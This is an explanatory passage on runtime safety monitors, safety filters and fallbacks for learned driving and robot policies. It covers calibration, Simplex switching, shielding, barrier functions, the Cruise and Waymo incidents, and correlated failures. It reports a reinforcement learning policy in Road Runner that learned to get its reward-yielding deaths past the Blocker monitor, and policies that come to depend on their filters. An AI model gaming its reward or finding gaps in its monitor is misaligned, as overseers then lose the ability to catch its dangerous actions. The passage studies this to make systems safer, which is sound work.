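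One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second alarm, though this uses up warning time. Images taken 0.1 s apart are nearly identical, so the same error tends to recur, and two false alarms in a row are more common than the one in a million pairs of safe decisions expected if false alarms were independent. With the Qwen judge, requiring two consecutive flags raised the share of alarms that marked a real mismatch from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%.

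Designers can also match the response to the strength of the alarm. When the lane-aware monitor raised an alarm only at the lowest score, 77% to 88% of its alarms marked real mismatches, but it detected at most 42% of all mismatches. This setting suits a disruptive response such as an emergency stop. A more sensitive setting detected at least 88% of mismatches, but most of its alarms were false, which is acceptable if the system only logs the plan for later review. TAIL-Safe can tolerate more false alarms than a car that brakes hard, because its usual response is a small correction to the arm's movement. Frequent false alarms also lead to alarm fatigue if they go to a person.

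### Setting a threshold from recorded failures

A lower threshold for a danger score reduces misses but increases false alarms. Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold so that the miss rate has a known upper bound. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, and Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to warning systems for cars and robots. In its simplest form it works as follows:

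1. Record N dangerous cases.
2. Compute the monitor's danger score for each case.
3. Take the lowest of these scores as the threshold.
4. In operation, raise an alarm whenever the score reaches the threshold.

The method works because the score of a new dangerous case from the same source as the N recorded ones is equally likely to take any rank among all N + 1 scores. The probability that it is the lowest, and the monitor misses it, is therefore 1/(N + 1). If the designer uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold, the miss probability is at most k/(N + 1). This holds for any scoring method, although a poor one will cause many false alarms.

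For a miss rate of at most 1%, the designer needs 1/(N + 1) ≤ 0.01, where N is the number of recorded failures, so N must be at least 99. Luo and colleagues recommend about 50% more than that to keep false alarms down. They also prove that with too few failures, a monitor that relies on the ranking of scores can meet the bound only by flagging many safe cases. With 49 failures and a 1% bound, it must flag at least half of the safe cases.

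The policy in the first section's example behaves dangerously once in 10,000 hours, so recording 99 failures would take almost a million hours. Developers therefore turn to simulation or accept a weaker bound. Feldman and colleagues used 25 simulated quadcopter crashes and a bound of 20%. The quadcopter collided with obstacles in 52% of flights without the monitor and in none of 50 flights with it. On recorded driving data, Luo and colleagues kept misses below a bound of 5%, with false-alarm rates below 1% in many tests.

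The bound is an average over all the sets of failures the designer might have recorded. If the threshold is the lowest of 99 scores, there is still a 0.98^99, or about 14%, chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2%. A designer who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% needs about 300 failures, in line with the 3/n rule.

The bound also does not guarantee advance warning. Feldman and colleagues count an alarm as successful if it comes by the moment a human observer marked as unsafe. If the observer marks the crash itself, an alarm at impact still counts. They suggest marking a point several time steps before the crash. A designer whose fallback needs two seconds should therefore calibrate the monitor on states recorded at least two seconds before the harm.

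Some designers instead set the threshold from successful runs, which are easier to collect. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses this method to limit the probability of a false alarm during a successful run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a similar method but omits a correction for the limited number of runs, so it treats the resulting error level as approximate. Neither method bounds the miss rate, because successful runs contain no information about the scores that failures produce.

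### When the bound lapses

The ranking argument assumes that the recorded failures and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. A change in conditions breaks this assumption. Suppose a designer calibrates a monitor to miss 1% of failures on dry roads. In winter, half the failures happen in snow, where the monitor misses 30%. The overall miss rate is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%, although the threshold and the calibration record have not changed. An update to the policy can have the same effect.

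Luo and colleagues suggest recalibrating with data from the new conditions, and note that about 50 unsafe examples were enough in most of their experiments. But those failures have to occur somewhere first, and the designer has no valid bound until they do. The guarantee also applies to each dangerous case separately, so it does not rule out misses that cluster together. Many monitors in a fleet could miss the same danger in the same fog, although Luo and colleagues found no strong clustering in two driving datasets.

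### Unfamiliar scenes and dangerous ones

Input monitors treat unfamiliar inputs as dangerous, which can cause false alarms. If a car follows a bus painted to look like an aquarium, the monitor raises an alarm because the image is unlike anything in the training data, even though the car is keeping a safe distance. Feldman and colleagues observed the same kind of error with their quadcopter. A monitor that flagged any state far from the recorded safe flights performed poorly, because harmless new starting positions were often far from those flights. A monitor that also measured the distance to recorded crashes raised fewer false alarms.

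Suppose a car on an ordinary street in clear weather plans a left turn into the kerb. An input monitor would not flag this, because the scene is familiar and only the action is wrong. Disagreement between copies of the policy may not reveal the error either, as the robot-arm experiment showed. Checking the path against the road edge would catch it. Comparing the path with the model's stated reasoning might also work. In *Drive the Thoughts*, one of the mismatches that the lane-aware monitor flagged was a turn of this kind.

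Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor substitute for a danger score, but it can indicate when a danger score is no longer reliable. TAIL-Safe's predictions fail when objects are far from their usual positions, and a conformal bound no longer holds when conditions change. An input monitor can detect some of these changes and slow the car before any specific danger appears. It cannot detect a policy update, which can introduce new failures in scenes that look the same as before.

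## Taking over from the policy: switches, filters and fallbacks

An alarm prevents harm only if something safer than the policy can act on it. Premise 3 states that such a fallback exists whenever the monitor acts. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback that supplies safe actions, and an intervention mechanism that determines when and how the fallback acts. The simplest mechanism is a switch between two controllers. Other mechanisms remove unsafe actions from the policy's choices, or change its action only as much as safety requires.

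### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made the case for such a switch in 2001. His design, called Simplex, lets a system use a controller that is too complex to verify by pairing it with a simpler, verified one. The complex one, called the high-performance controller, does the job well. In a self-driving car, it is the learned policy. Engineers can prove that the simpler one, called the high-assurance controller, keeps the car safe when it starts from any state in a known set, the recoverable set. This controller might do no more than brake in a straight line. A decision module connects one controller or the other to the steering and brakes.

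Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state the car will reach by the next cycle if it carries out that action.
3. If the predicted state is inside the recoverable set, the car carries out the action.
4. If not, the simple controller takes control at once, while the car is still inside the set.

The switch must happen before the car leaves the recoverable set, because outside it the simple controller can no longer avoid harm. A car that starts inside the set and follows these steps stays safe, whatever the policy proposes. The proof therefore doesn't depend on any assumptions about the neural network, but it does depend on the accuracy of the prediction and the recoverable set, both of which engineers calculate from a model of the vehicle.

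### Where the recoverable set ends

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, and the fallback brakes at a constant rate b after a delay τ (tau). The delay covers the alarm, the switch and the time the brakes take to respond. The car is in the recoverable set if its distance from the obstacle is at least

d = v·τ + v² / (2b)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25 m. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it is 4.5 + 37.5 = 42 m.

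If the designers assumed a dry road and it rains, the decision module still switches at 23.25 m. After the delay, 18.75 m remain, and the car hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2·3·18.75) ≈ 10.6 m/s, or 38 km/h. No component failed, since the monitor raised the alarm at the specified distance and the fallback braked as hard as the road allowed. The error was in the vehicle model, and the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

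The designers could use 42 m in all weather, but the car would brake on dry roads for obstacles that the policy was about to handle. They could instead estimate the road's grip during the journey, but the boundary would then depend on another measurement that may be wrong. They also need to add 1.5 m for the distance the car travels between checks if the decision module runs ten times a second, and another metre if the distance sensor has an error of up to 1 m.

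### Shielding

A switch hands the whole task to the fallback. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a more selective method, shielding, which blocks only unsafe actions. Designers write the safety specification in temporal logic and build a simplified model of the surroundings with a finite number of states. Software then computes, for each state, which actions leave a safe way to continue no matter what the surroundings do next. The shield can offer the policy only these actions, or let the policy choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

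For example, suppose the car above is on a dry road, 30 m from the obstacle, and must choose what to do for the next half second:

| Action | Distance left after 0.5 s | Distance the fallback would then need | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 22.25 m | 26.1 m | remove |
| Hold speed | 22.5 m | 23.25 m | remove |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 22.9 m | 19.2 m | allow |

None of these actions causes a collision within the half second, but the shield removes two of them because the fallback could no longer stop the car afterwards.

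The number of states limits this method. A model of ten variables with 100 possible values each has 10²⁰ states, too many to list. Designers of larger systems often check the predicted risk of each action instead. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that gives a car a risk budget for each journey and sets a limit for each step by dividing what remains by the number of steps left. With a budget of 10 points for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 points per step. If the car has used 6 points after 50 steps, the limit falls to 0.08. The shield lowers the limit further in dense or rapidly changing traffic.

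In four simulated driving tasks, this shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The average minimum distance from other cars in the merging task fell from 25.4 to 19.8, so the shield did not reduce collisions merely by keeping the car further away. According to the accompanying theorem, every action the car carries out respects the limit if an action within the limit is always available. That condition is premise 3, so the theorem cannot be evidence for it.

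### Control barrier functions

Steering and braking are continuous, so a filter can also adjust an action slightly instead of replacing it. A control barrier function h(x) measures how far the state x is inside a safe set: it is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The filter looks for the action u that is closest to the policy's action u_π and does not let h fall too fast:

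minimise |u − u_π|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −k·h(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under action u, and k is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large and the state is allowed to move towards it quickly. At the boundary, h = 0, so h must not fall further. If the policy's action satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For the car approaching an obstacle, ignoring the delay, a suitable function is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance: h = d − v²/(2b). The condition then limits the car's acceleration a to

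a ≤ b·(k·h/v − 1)

Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle at v = 15 m/s, with maximum braking b = 6 m/s² and k = 1 per second. At 33.75 m from the obstacle, h = 15 m and the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it is still travelling at 15 m/s at 26.25 m, it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 18.75 m it must brake at the full 6 m/s². A smaller k makes the filter act earlier and more gently. A Simplex switch would let the policy drive until the last safe moment and then brake fully.

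The filter works only if some available action satisfies the condition. In this example, full braking always does if the car can brake at 6 m/s². On the wet road, the filter commands 6 m/s² but the car brakes at only 3 m/s², so the filter has the same weakness as the switch.

### When control may return to the policy

After an intervention, the system must decide when the policy may drive again. If it returns control as soon as the car is back inside the recoverable set, the policy may repeat the same mistake, and control can alternate rapidly between the policy and the fallback. One remedy is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum period. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving supervisor whose fallback keeps control for at least 20 steps, or about a second, and returns it only once the car meets the safety conditions again.

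Cao and colleagues blend the two actions instead of switching between them:

action = (1 − λ)·(policy's action) + λ·(fallback's action)

The fallback's weight in the blend, λ, rises from 0 to 1 as the margin of safety shrinks and falls as the margin recovers, so control returns to the policy gradually. The method is intended for policies that continue to learn during operation. When a switch replaces the policy's action, the result no longer depends on what the policy proposed, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. But a blend of two safe actions is not always safe, because if the policy steers left around a lorry and the fallback steers right, averaging the two steers the vehicle into the lorry.

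A better test for returning control is whether the policy can stay safe from the current state without help. Guan and Li (2026) built their method on this test in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*. They define a policy's feasible set as the states from which it would remain safe indefinitely. Outside that set, they correct the policy only where a correction can bring the car safely back into it. This is a stricter requirement than avoiding a collision. In one of their examples, a suitable controller could have kept a car safe on a motorway slip road but could not have returned it to the original policy's feasible set.

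One network estimates the feasibility F of the current state, and another estimates its recoverability G, which is higher when the car can return sooner. A third network adds a correction to the policy's planned path. The correction starts when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it continues until F rises above 0.9. The wide gap between 0.3 and 0.9 prevents rapid switching. The original policy's parameters do not change.

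Guan and Li tested the method in 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The correction, which changes the policy only in selected states, repaired 117 of these (48%) but made 13 of the 1,464 safe scenarios unsafe, so the number of unsafe scenarios fell by 43% to 140. For comparison, they also retrained the whole policy by reinforcement learning on the same data. This repaired 45.5% of the unsafe scenarios but made 593 of the safe ones unsafe.

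In one of the repaired scenarios, the original policy braked as another vehicle entered the car's path, and the two vehicles collided. The corrected policy accelerated from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s over three brief interventions, and the car passed with 0.53 m to spare. When the researchers removed either of the first two interventions, the car collided. The other vehicle followed its recorded path in every run, so the test does not show how a driver would have reacted to the faster car.

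Guan and Li prove that the car remains safe if every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. The proof assumes that each action has one predictable result and that F and G are exact, but the deployed method uses networks to estimate both. When G is below 0.1, the correction also does not start, and the policy that is heading for danger keeps control. A real car would need another response in those states, such as braking, which can reduce the speed of a collision even when it cannot prevent one.

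### Braking as the only fallback

Many designs simply brake when the monitor raises an alarm. Li and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 16 routes that included night, rain and fog. Their monitor braked hard whenever the predicted time to a collision fell below two seconds. The driving score, which measures the share of the route completed and deducts penalties for infractions, fell from 32.49 to 22.02 out of 100. False alarms made the car stop and restart until it ran out of time. The infraction penalties also got worse, so the car covered less distance without driving more safely.

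Results with *AutoAgent0*, the system that checks recovery manoeuvres before the car carries them out, show the trade-off more clearly. Its developers added one component at a time to an existing driving policy in simulation:

| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a rule-based check and cautious braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected information about the scene as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
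| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Checking each path and braking when none passed prevented most collisions, but slightly fewer journeys succeeded because the car often had no way to continue. The second addition, which cross-checks camera and laser data for missed or imaginary objects, removed some dangers and some needless stops. Recovery manoeuvres let the car get past blockages, and the success rate rose again. However, collisions nearly tripled compared with braking alone, because driving around an obstacle is riskier than staying still.

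*AutoAgent0* has a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) choose a manoeuvre from a small library that includes creeping forward, going around and reversing. Software calculates a path for the chosen manoeuvre and checks it against the same rules as the policy's paths. If the path fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to three times. The choice of manoeuvre matters more than the size of the library. When the developers picked manoeuvres at random, 73.0% of routes succeeded and there were 0.210 collisions per route, both worse than with braking.

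The developers also compared *AutoAgent0* with their own versions of other methods, running each method once on each of 160 routes. The unaided policy succeeded on 63.8% of routes. Braking whenever the car broke the RSS distance rule reduced this to 55.6%, and slowing down when the policy seemed uncertain reduced it to 46.3%. *AutoAgent0* reached 83.8%. However, the vision-language model takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, and at 15 m/s a car travels 30 m in two seconds. A moving car therefore needs a fast fallback such as braking, and can use the slower search once it has dealt with the immediate danger.

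### A supervisor whose rules never fired

An intervention mechanism can also affect driving when it never intervenes. The supervisor that Li and colleagues built is a Simplex design. Its high-performance controller is LMDrive, a driving model that takes camera images, laser scans and text instructions. Its fallback is a rule-based driver in CARLA that has a detailed map and the exact positions of all other road users. The supervisor switches to the fallback in two cases:

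- The route requires a turn at the next junction, but the planned path does not bear at least 20° in that direction.
- The model applies the throttle, but the car stays almost stationary for 1.5 s.

Neither rule fired in any of the 96 logged runs, so the fallback never drove. Yet when the researchers added the supervisor to a version of LMDrive that received more detailed descriptions of the traffic, the average driving score fell from 40.45 to 35.74. The software around the switch also limited steering to 80% of its range and throttle to 90% at every step, even when no rule fired. These limits were the only way the supervisor could have affected the car in these runs.

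Li and colleagues suggest that the detailed descriptions led the model to steer more sharply around hazards and that the limit cut these manoeuvres short. Without the descriptions, the model steered less sharply and the supervisor made little difference to the score. The explanation is plausible, but none of their ten test configurations removed only the limits from the supervisor. The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores also overlap slightly, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

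A fixed limit on steering is an intervention, even though it only makes the car's movements gentler. It can shrink the recoverable set by ruling out the sharp turn that would avoid a collision. The car never used the switch or the fallback, so the experiment gives no evidence about either. A developer who compared only the scores with and without the supervisor could easily have attributed the difference to the switching rules.

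### Stopping partway through a task

Whether stopping is safe depends on what the machine is doing at that moment. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated robot arms that follow spoken-style instructions, such as to place a wine bottle on a rack. The original policy began a task, then control passed to a version that other methods had retrained not to perform it.

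Some retrained policies refused to turn on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on in nearly every run when they took over partway through. Others didn't finish the forbidden task but dropped the bottle. A test that only checks whether the robot completed the forbidden task would count a dropped bottle as a success.

The researchers' own method teaches the policy to hold still. They took demonstrations of the forbidden task and replaced the recorded movements with a command to keep the arm where it is and the gripper as it was. The policy learned this response for every stage of the task, and trained on the original demonstrations of permitted tasks at the same time. Averaged over three groups of tasks, the results after the change of control were:

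| Policy | Completed the forbidden task | Dropped an object or had a similar incident |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Retrained to move away from the demonstrations | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Retrained to return the arm to its starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Retrained to hold still | 1.3% | 0% |

In the two groups for which the researchers tested each part of the training separately, the policy still succeeded at 96.9% and 93.1% of permitted tasks, down from 99.2% and 94.2%. When they left out the demonstrations of permitted tasks, the policy succeeded at none of them.

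The researchers chose only tasks in which a scripted hold had already proved safe. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn a suitable way to stop, but not that one exists for every task. For example, an arm holding a pan over a flame can't wait indefinitely the way one holding a bottle can. The learned response is also part of the same network as the rest of the policy, so an input that causes the policy to fail could disable the fallback too.

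### The Cruise collision of October 2023

An automated car might stop in its lane or pull over to the side of the road to reach the minimal risk condition. Engineers call either one a minimal risk manoeuvre. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, an automated car hit someone and then injured them while pulling over, although pulling over usually seems safer than stopping in the lane because it takes the car out of traffic.

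Cruise gave its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Its software chose among several collision responses based on the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. It misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward".

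The car had already stopped, and staying there would have avoided the second injury. The fallback caused that injury by moving the car again, a manoeuvre it chose based on an incorrect classification of the collision. A verified braking controller would not have solved this problem, because the error was the decision to move. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary.

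A designer could make the car stay put by default after any collision and move only when its sensors establish that nobody is under or close to it. If the sensors cannot observe the space under the car, it has to wait for a person to check. While it waits, the car may block a lane, hold up an ambulance or be hit by other traffic. Cruise had designed the pull-over to reduce such risks, and in many collisions pulling over may well be the better choice. Cruise's review of past driving data and simulations took about three weeks, partly because the circumstances were so rare. Ordinary testing is unlikely to cover such a combination.

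### Driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a person also has limits, as a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed. Nearly a third of the city lost power and many traffic lights went dark, according to Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

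Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where every driver must stop and take turns, and they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm their choice. According to Waymo's account of a power cut, reproduced by Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog delayed the answers. The delays added to the congestion, although Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut. Stanford CIS also notes that some of the halted taxis were blocking one another.

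If cars send 30 requests a minute and remote workers can answer only 20, the backlog reaches 300 after half an hour, and a new request waits 15 minutes for its turn. Each car follows a cautious rule that works well when requests are rare, but the rule fails in a power cut because many cars need the same few people at once.

Premise 3 therefore has to hold for the fleet as well as for each car. A developer who tests one car at one dark junction would see the fallback work, because a worker answers within seconds. To find the weakness, the developer has to simulate hundreds of simultaneous requests, with halted cars blocking those that could still move.

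As the power cut continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in groups, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication. The company then began an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts. If this lets them cross more dark junctions without sending a request, the queue will be shorter, but more of the crossings will depend on the policy alone.

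## Whether the monitor fails when the policy fails

Premise 4 requires that the monitor and the fallback do not fail when the policy does. Even a small overlap in failures can remove most of the protection, because the monitor matters only when the policy is wrong.

Suppose that a policy fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and that its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the two events are independent, the chance of both in a given hour is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in 10 million. Now suppose that 10% of the policy's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor. If β is this share and m is the monitor's miss rate for all other failures, the proportion of failures that get past the monitor is

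β + (1 − β)·m = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009

An unprotected failure then occurs about once in 100,000 hours, 100 times as often as if the policy and monitor failed independently. Improving the monitor so that m fell to one in a million would barely change this rate, because shared causes account for nearly all the remaining failures. β would have to fall to about 0.1% for shared causes to produce no more unprotected failures than ordinary misses do.

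One miss in 1,000 is also an optimistic figure for a learned monitor. *SMARLA* (2023) tests a monitor that uses a policy's Q-values to predict safety violations. The monitor predicted all 99 violations in one simple control task and all 132 in another, but only 40 of 59 in simulated motorway driving. By the 3/n rule, even predicting all 132 is compatible with a miss rate of about 2%. At the motorway miss rate, the policy in the example would have an unprotected failure about every 31,000 hours.

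### What a policy and its monitor can share

A shared cause can enter at any stage from design to maintenance:

- Sensors: *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it watches, so anything the sensors fail to register is hidden from both.
- Training data: if no recording contains an overturned lorry, both components have to extrapolate when they meet one. Designers can collect separate data for the monitor. *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (2016) did so for a simulated car, although the safety network had the same architecture as a network that supplied the car's reward.
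- Human labellers: if annotators regularly mark a harmful combination of drugs as acceptable, the policy learns to suggest it and the monitor learns to allow it.
- Written rules: if engineers misread a requirement and build both components from their misreading, the two will agree with each other and both be wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, describes this as a common-mode failure.
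- Updates: a new map with a wrong speed limit misleads both components at the same moment, in every car that installs it.

The fallback can also fail for the same reason as the policy. Ice that makes a car slide out of its lane also lengthens the distance the fallback needs to stop the car.

The policy and the monitor can also fail together without sharing any part, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose half of the policy's failures happen in fog, and the monitor misses one failure in five in fog and one in 1,000 otherwise. The monitor then misses 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 10%, of the policy's failures, the same as in the example with shared causes. Separate suppliers and code would not change this figure, but a sensor less affected by fog might.

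A developer can have one language model draft a legal opinion and a second copy of the model check it without seeing the first one's reasoning. *Who Verifies the Builder?* warns that their errors may remain partly correlated, since both copies have the same training data and tendencies. The paper proposes testing whether separate contexts are enough or the checker has to be a different model.

Engineers can measure how much the failures of a system and its checker overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a test set of cases with known flaws, some produced by the system under test and some planted independently, along with matching cases that have no flaw. Engineers then calculate how often the system and its checker fail on the same case, separately for each type of fault, because a checker can be independent for one type and not for another. A laser-based braking monitor might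 catch nearly every stationary obstacle that a camera-based policy misses, yet be no better at recognising a police officer's hand signals.

### A classifier that learned to imitate human overseers

Many designers train monitors on human interventions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in three Atari games and treated one outcome in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

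The experiment had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game while the policy learned. The person blocked each catastrophic action and substituted a safe one, and the policy received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold low enough to avoid misses, at the cost of more false alarms.
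3. The Blocker replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

Without oversight, the policies caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, but with oversight they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also worked on policies it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. So when the danger was simple and visible, the monitor's success did not depend on the policy.

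In Road Runner, the policy had an incentive to die, because dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, where points are easier to earn. An early Blocker stopped the policy from doing this in the usual way, but after 16 million frames the policy learned to move along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer. The Blocker missed these deaths, presumably because that part of the screen looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

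The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. So the first Blocker's misses came partly from labeling errors. Those misses were also far from independent of the policy's failures, because a policy that gains reward from a catastrophe will keep trying variations until one gets past the monitor.

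Saunders and colleagues estimated the time human oversight takes by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong this was 0.8 s × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. A policy that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone would try to enter it about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. A modern network might need fewer examples, but the time required still rises as the policy gets safer. For a policy that fails once in 10,000 hours, collecting 120 examples would take 1.2 million hours of watching.

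Two of the researchers acted as the overseers, and they chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. Many dangers in driving or medicine cannot be averted that late.

### A monitor that shares the policy's view of the world

In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) describe a later robot-arm monitor that reduces the need for constant watching by signaling for human help when it predicts trouble.

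An encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a list of numbers. The policy chooses an action from this list, and a second network, the dynamics model, predicts what the list will be after that action. The monitor alternates the two to simulate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It then makes two checks. The first measures how far the predicted states lie from those in the original demonstrations. The second uses a classifier to estimate whether the robot is heading for a failure, and calls for help only if at least five of the last ten states look dangerous.

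The classifier learns from the moments just before a person intervened, so it needs no recorded failures. This assumes that people step in when they judge the robot to be close to failing. A person supervised the whole first round to supply these examples. After each round, the researchers retrained the policy and the monitor on all the data collected up to that point.

| Task | Success in round 3 with this monitor | With ThriftyDAgger |
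|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% |

ThriftyDAgger is an earlier method that asks for help in states that seem unfamiliar or risky. The success rates include the human help, so they measure the human and policy together. In a separate test, the researchers compared the time steps that the monitor flagged with those that a human supervisor considered dangerous. The two agreed on only 21% to 32% of the steps that either flagged, although the earlier methods did worse. Only one person supervised each task, so the monitor may have learned that person's habits.

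The shared encoder makes this monitor capable because it lets the monitor predict what this particular policy will do next, and both components learn from the same limited data. But the encoder can also make both fail together. If it gives almost the same numbers for a gear that is seated correctly and one that is slightly tilted, the policy will not correct the tilt and the classifier will have little to detect. The published tests do not measure how often this happens.

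*UniIntervene++* uses an intervention agent that decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control. The agent learns during operation together with the policy. The design keeps human takeover as an external backstop, so the person is the only safeguard that does not learn from the same experience as the policy.

### Training the policy with the monitor switched on

In Road Runner, the policy learned while the Blocker was intervening. Many developers train this way on purpose, because the interventions prevent accidents during training and the policy adapts to them. They have to decide whether to also penalize the policy for each intervention.

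If a safety filter still works when the policy fails, a policy trained with it may leave safety to the filter. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) trained simulated ships with a filter that corrected dangerous commands, then switched the filter off and ran 100 tests among stationary obstacles. Ships trained without a penalty for interventions or for sailing close to obstacles avoided a collision in 23% of the tests. Ships penalized for each intervention avoided one in 94%, and ships penalized for sailing close to obstacles, whether or not the filter intervened, avoided one in 99%.

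The size of the penalty matters as well. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight and deducted points in proportion to the square of each correction. They then measured its tracking score, out of 250, with and without the filter:

| Weight of the penalty | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
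|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A developer who looked only at the scores with the filter would choose a penalty weight of 1, which produced a drone that could hardly fly without the filter. Even the drones trained with heavier penalties broke the safety limits without the filter, though less often. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found a similar trade-off for a simulated running robot, in which larger penalties made the trained policy safer but lowered its score.

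The case for omitting the penalty comes from theory. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can ignore safety during training and still perform as well as the best safe policy, if the filter is perfect and intervenes only when it has to. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes the related point that a policy trained inside a filter learns to cooperate with it, and so needs the same filter in deployment. Both results are useful to a designer with a filter that good, but they offer little assurance when the filter misses some dangerous actions, because a policy that relies on it will propose such actions more often. If the policy in the opening example went from one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours to one every 100, the same monitor would let one through every 100,000 hours.

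Penalising a policy during training for the failures its monitor catches can make the policy safer without making the monitored system safer. Suppose a policy fails 1,000 times over 10 million hours, and an independent monitor catches 999 of those failures. Penalised training then removes 90% of the failures the monitor catches, but not the one it misses, which carries no penalty. About 101 failures remain, and one still gets through. The policy on its own is now about ten times safer, but the monitored system is no safer than before. The monitor's miss rate has risen from one in 1,000 to about one in 100, because the failure it misses is now a larger share of the total.

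The outcome can be even worse if training introduces new failures that the monitor cannot detect. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a vehicle with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that further training could make the controller safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe. In the example, this would happen if training halved the policy's failures to 500 but raised the monitor's misses from one to five. A developer therefore has to measure the miss rate again on the newly trained policy's failures.

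A penalty cannot replace the monitor either. Saunders and colleagues also tested policies that were penalized but not blocked, and these never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, a policy that had mastered the game under the Blocker still attempted the forbidden move about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped when the researchers halted learning and made the policy always choose its preferred action, which suggests that continued training made it forget the danger. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies with a strong penalty and no shield were also generally less safe than shielded ones. In the same experiment, performance dropped when the researchers updated the shield, their monitor, and recovered only as the policy adapted.

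### What Waymo and NVIDIA have disclosed

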